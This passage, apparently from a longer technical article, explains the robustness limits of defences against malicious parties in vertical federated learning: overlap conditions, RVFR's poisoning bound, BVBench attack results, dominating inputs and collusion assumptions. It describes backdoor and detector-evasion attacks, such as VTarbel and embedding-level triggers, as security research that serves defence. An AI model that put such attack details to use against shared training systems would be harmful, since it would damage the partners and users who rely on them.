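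$$\sum_{i\notin A}\|v_i\|+\sum_{i\in A}\|e_i-v_i\|\;\ge\;\sum_{i\notin A}\|v_i\|-\sum_{i\in A}\|v_i\|+\sum_{i\in A}\|e_i\|\;>\;\sum_{i\in A}\|e_i\|.$$

The true combination is therefore always the closest, however large the errors are.

The condition can hold only if any two possible combinations differ in more than $2q$ parties' embeddings. If every party holds the same features, all $M$ embeddings differ and the server can tolerate any number of attackers below $M/2$, as in horizontal training. Anna and Ben differ in only one embedding, so the server cannot tolerate even one attacker.

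Between these extremes, the limit depends on the information that the fewest parties can confirm. Suppose three of seven parties record activity: the wearables company, a phone company and a chain of gyms. If two applicants can differ in their activity alone, the insurer can tolerate at most one attacker among the seven parties. Tolerating even one requires the three parties' embeddings to differ by similar amounts between the two applicants. If the wearables company's embedding differs by 10 and the other two by 2 each, the condition fails because the two smaller differences add up to 4, which is less than 10.

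Overlap also makes it possible to do without a party. CoPur can fill in missing embeddings as long as no two possible combinations of embeddings match on all the ones that arrive. In the seven-party example, the insurer might therefore need only one of the three activity embeddings if it knew which two to ignore.

However, companies use vertical training because their features complement one another. To protect itself against one malicious supplier of activity data, the insurer would need three suppliers, and the second and third would probably add little to the model's accuracy.

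Another option is for each party to predict the label separately. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) adapts robust averaging to systems that combine the outputs of several clients' models for the same task. The insurer could similarly train one classifier per party and combine their votes. A majority bound would then make sense again, but a party whose features hardly predict risk would vote almost at random, and no classifier could learn from combinations of different parties' features.

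### What the proofs require

RVFR's theorem requires sufficient overlap and more than $M/2$ of the $M$ parties to be honest. It allows one attacker among four parties, but requires both parties to be honest when there are only two, as in one of RVFR's experimental settings.

RVFR also tries to withstand backdoors planted during training. The server first trains each party's local model separately, so that a malicious party cannot influence the gradients that the others receive. It then fits the autoencoder on the assumption that attackers have poisoned the embeddings of only a small share $\beta$ of customers. The supporting proof covers only linear autoencoders and requires

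$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\;\le\;\frac{9}{121\,\mu r},$$

where $r$ is the number of dimensions in which the honest embeddings vary. The number $\mu$ is at least 1, and is larger if a few customers determine some of those dimensions. Even with $\mu=1$, the largest permitted share is 6.9 per cent for one dimension and 0.74 per cent for ten. Many backdoor experiments poison 1 per cent of the training data, which would already be too much in the second case. The method may work beyond this limit, but without the guarantee.

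CoPur assumes that nobody attacks during training. Liu and colleagues defend this for their own setting, where the parties are sensors all owned by the classifier's operator, who can protect them during training. But they acknowledge that a malicious party in vertical federated learning would probably attack during both training and prediction. CoPur's limit is therefore better suited to an operator whose sensors might be hacked after training than to an insurer with a dishonest partner.

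The autoencoder will also make some errors. If its total error on the true embeddings is at most $\delta$, the server can recover them only approximately, and the two sides of the overlap condition must differ by more than $2\delta$ except when the difference between combinations is small. *RIP*, which proposes another defence, objects that malicious changes close to the possible combinations may survive. Liu and colleagues suggest smoothing the classifier so that errors of this size cannot change its prediction. In 2025, *Robust Federated Inference* still described CoPur as preliminary work in an area that had received little attention.

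### How much of the input an attacker needs

The malicious parties' share of the classifier's input might seem a better guide than their number. When $K$ parties send embeddings of equal length, each supplies $1/K$ of the input. Zhao and colleagues varied this share in BVBench by dividing the Satellite data among different numbers of parties. A single attacker supplied 50 per cent of the input with two parties and 6.25 per cent with sixteen.

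The number of parties strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. But attacks that put the trigger directly into the embedding outperformed those that put it into the features, whether there were two parties or sixteen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the local model weakens a trigger in the features before it reaches the classifier.

BVBench's main comparison used all sixteen parties, and the attacker held 6.25 per cent of the input. On Satellite, BackSplitVFL still succeeded every time. LMP, which also attacks embeddings, succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the other seven attacks stayed below 40 per cent. A 6.25 per cent share is therefore not a safe limit.

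Suppose a classifier adds up one number from each of sixteen parties and approves an applicant if the total is positive. If the fifteen honest parties each contribute −1, the attacker can secure approval by contributing 16. An attacker with a smaller share of the input would only have to contribute a larger number.

If the insurer limited each contribution to between −3 and 3, the attacker could not overturn a total of −15 but could still overturn a total of −2. This limit resembles norm bounding in horizontal training. In BVBench, a related defence that normalises embeddings reduced the average attack success rate on NUSWIDE from 83 to 54 per cent, about as much as adding noise to the gradients did. On Vehicle, it left the rate at 74 per cent.

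### Inputs that dominate a prediction

An attacker may not need to interfere with training. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022; published at a security conference in 2023) examines adversarial dominating inputs, which are inputs from one party that push the joint prediction in the direction that party wants and make the other parties' contributions negligible. Pang and colleagues proved that such inputs exist in typical vertical systems and used gradients to construct them.

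The researchers also searched for such inputs with fuzz testing, which automatically tries many altered inputs. They guided the search with a saliency score, which measures how much the other parties' inputs affect the result. They wanted to find weaknesses before an attacker did.

Dominating inputs can also cost the other parties money. If the insurer pays its partners according to how much they contribute to predictions, a company that makes the healthcare centre's data irrelevant also takes the centre's share of the payment.

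Later work pays more attention to whether the active party would notice the attack. VTarbel adjusts its inputs to get past a detector. BackSplitVFL keeps its embeddings within the largest values seen in clean data, but Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean values easily exposed these embeddings. A party that has to exaggerate its embeddings to outweigh the others is easier to catch than one whose ordinary embeddings already have a large influence on the model's output.

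### Two attackers can help or hinder each other

Zhao and colleagues also tested two malicious parties on NUSWIDE, which has five parties. When both attackers wanted the same label, their attacks succeeded substantially more often than a single attacker's. When they wanted different labels, they interfered with each other and did worse. In the main comparison, five of the nine attacks already exceeded 94 per cent on this dataset with one attacker, so a second attacker could substantially improve only the other four.

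The defences did little against two attackers with the same target. When the targets differed, a defence such as VFLIP could suppress one attacker's backdoor and thereby make the other's more successful. It is therefore hard to judge the danger from two malicious parties out of five without knowing whether they cooperate.

How closely the attackers cooperate matters too. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* treats them as a network in which only some pairs can communicate. Connected attackers share their features, which gives each a fuller view of every example. In the paper's experiments on images, better-connected attackers succeeded more often. The paper also proves a bound on how far the attack can keep training from converging to a good model, and interprets this effect as growing with connectivity.

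### One attacker, no collusion and an honest active party

Without a majority bound, researchers often assume that there is only one attacker, that the passive parties do not collude and that the active party is honest. They seldom argue for these assumptions.

With one active and one passive party, the passive party is the only possible attacker if the active party is assumed to be honest. Many of the earlier attacks reviewed in the cooperative study use this arrangement. With more passive parties, the assumption that only one is malicious needs a justification. One reason is that separate companies have contracts to lose, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argued for horizontal training between organisations. But the cooperative study gives a reason to expect several attackers in networks of devices, where someone who can hijack one drone or infect one sensor may be able to do the same to others.

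In their work on VMask, the defence that hides layers of a passive party's model, Tan and colleagues assume that passive parties follow the protocol and do not collude, although an attacker may control one of them. They give no argument for this, but they defend at length another assumption, that the active party can obtain auxiliary data, with examples from data markets, logistics and banking and a discussion of European privacy law.

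How much VMask protects probably depends on the assumption about collusion. It limits what each party could infer alone, but two parties that combined their embeddings might infer more.

Researchers also tend to assume that the active party is honest when they describe the system. In their survey *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024) introduce a "trust-worthy coordinator" that manages secure communication and matches the parties' records, and they allow the active party to take this role. But they also warn that any participant can try to reconstruct the others' original features, so the active party could too.

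We have more reason to trust the insurer to want accurate predictions, because it would lose money on bad ones. But it might also want to see its partners' raw data, and if it pays them according to how useful their data are, it has a reason to understate that usefulness.
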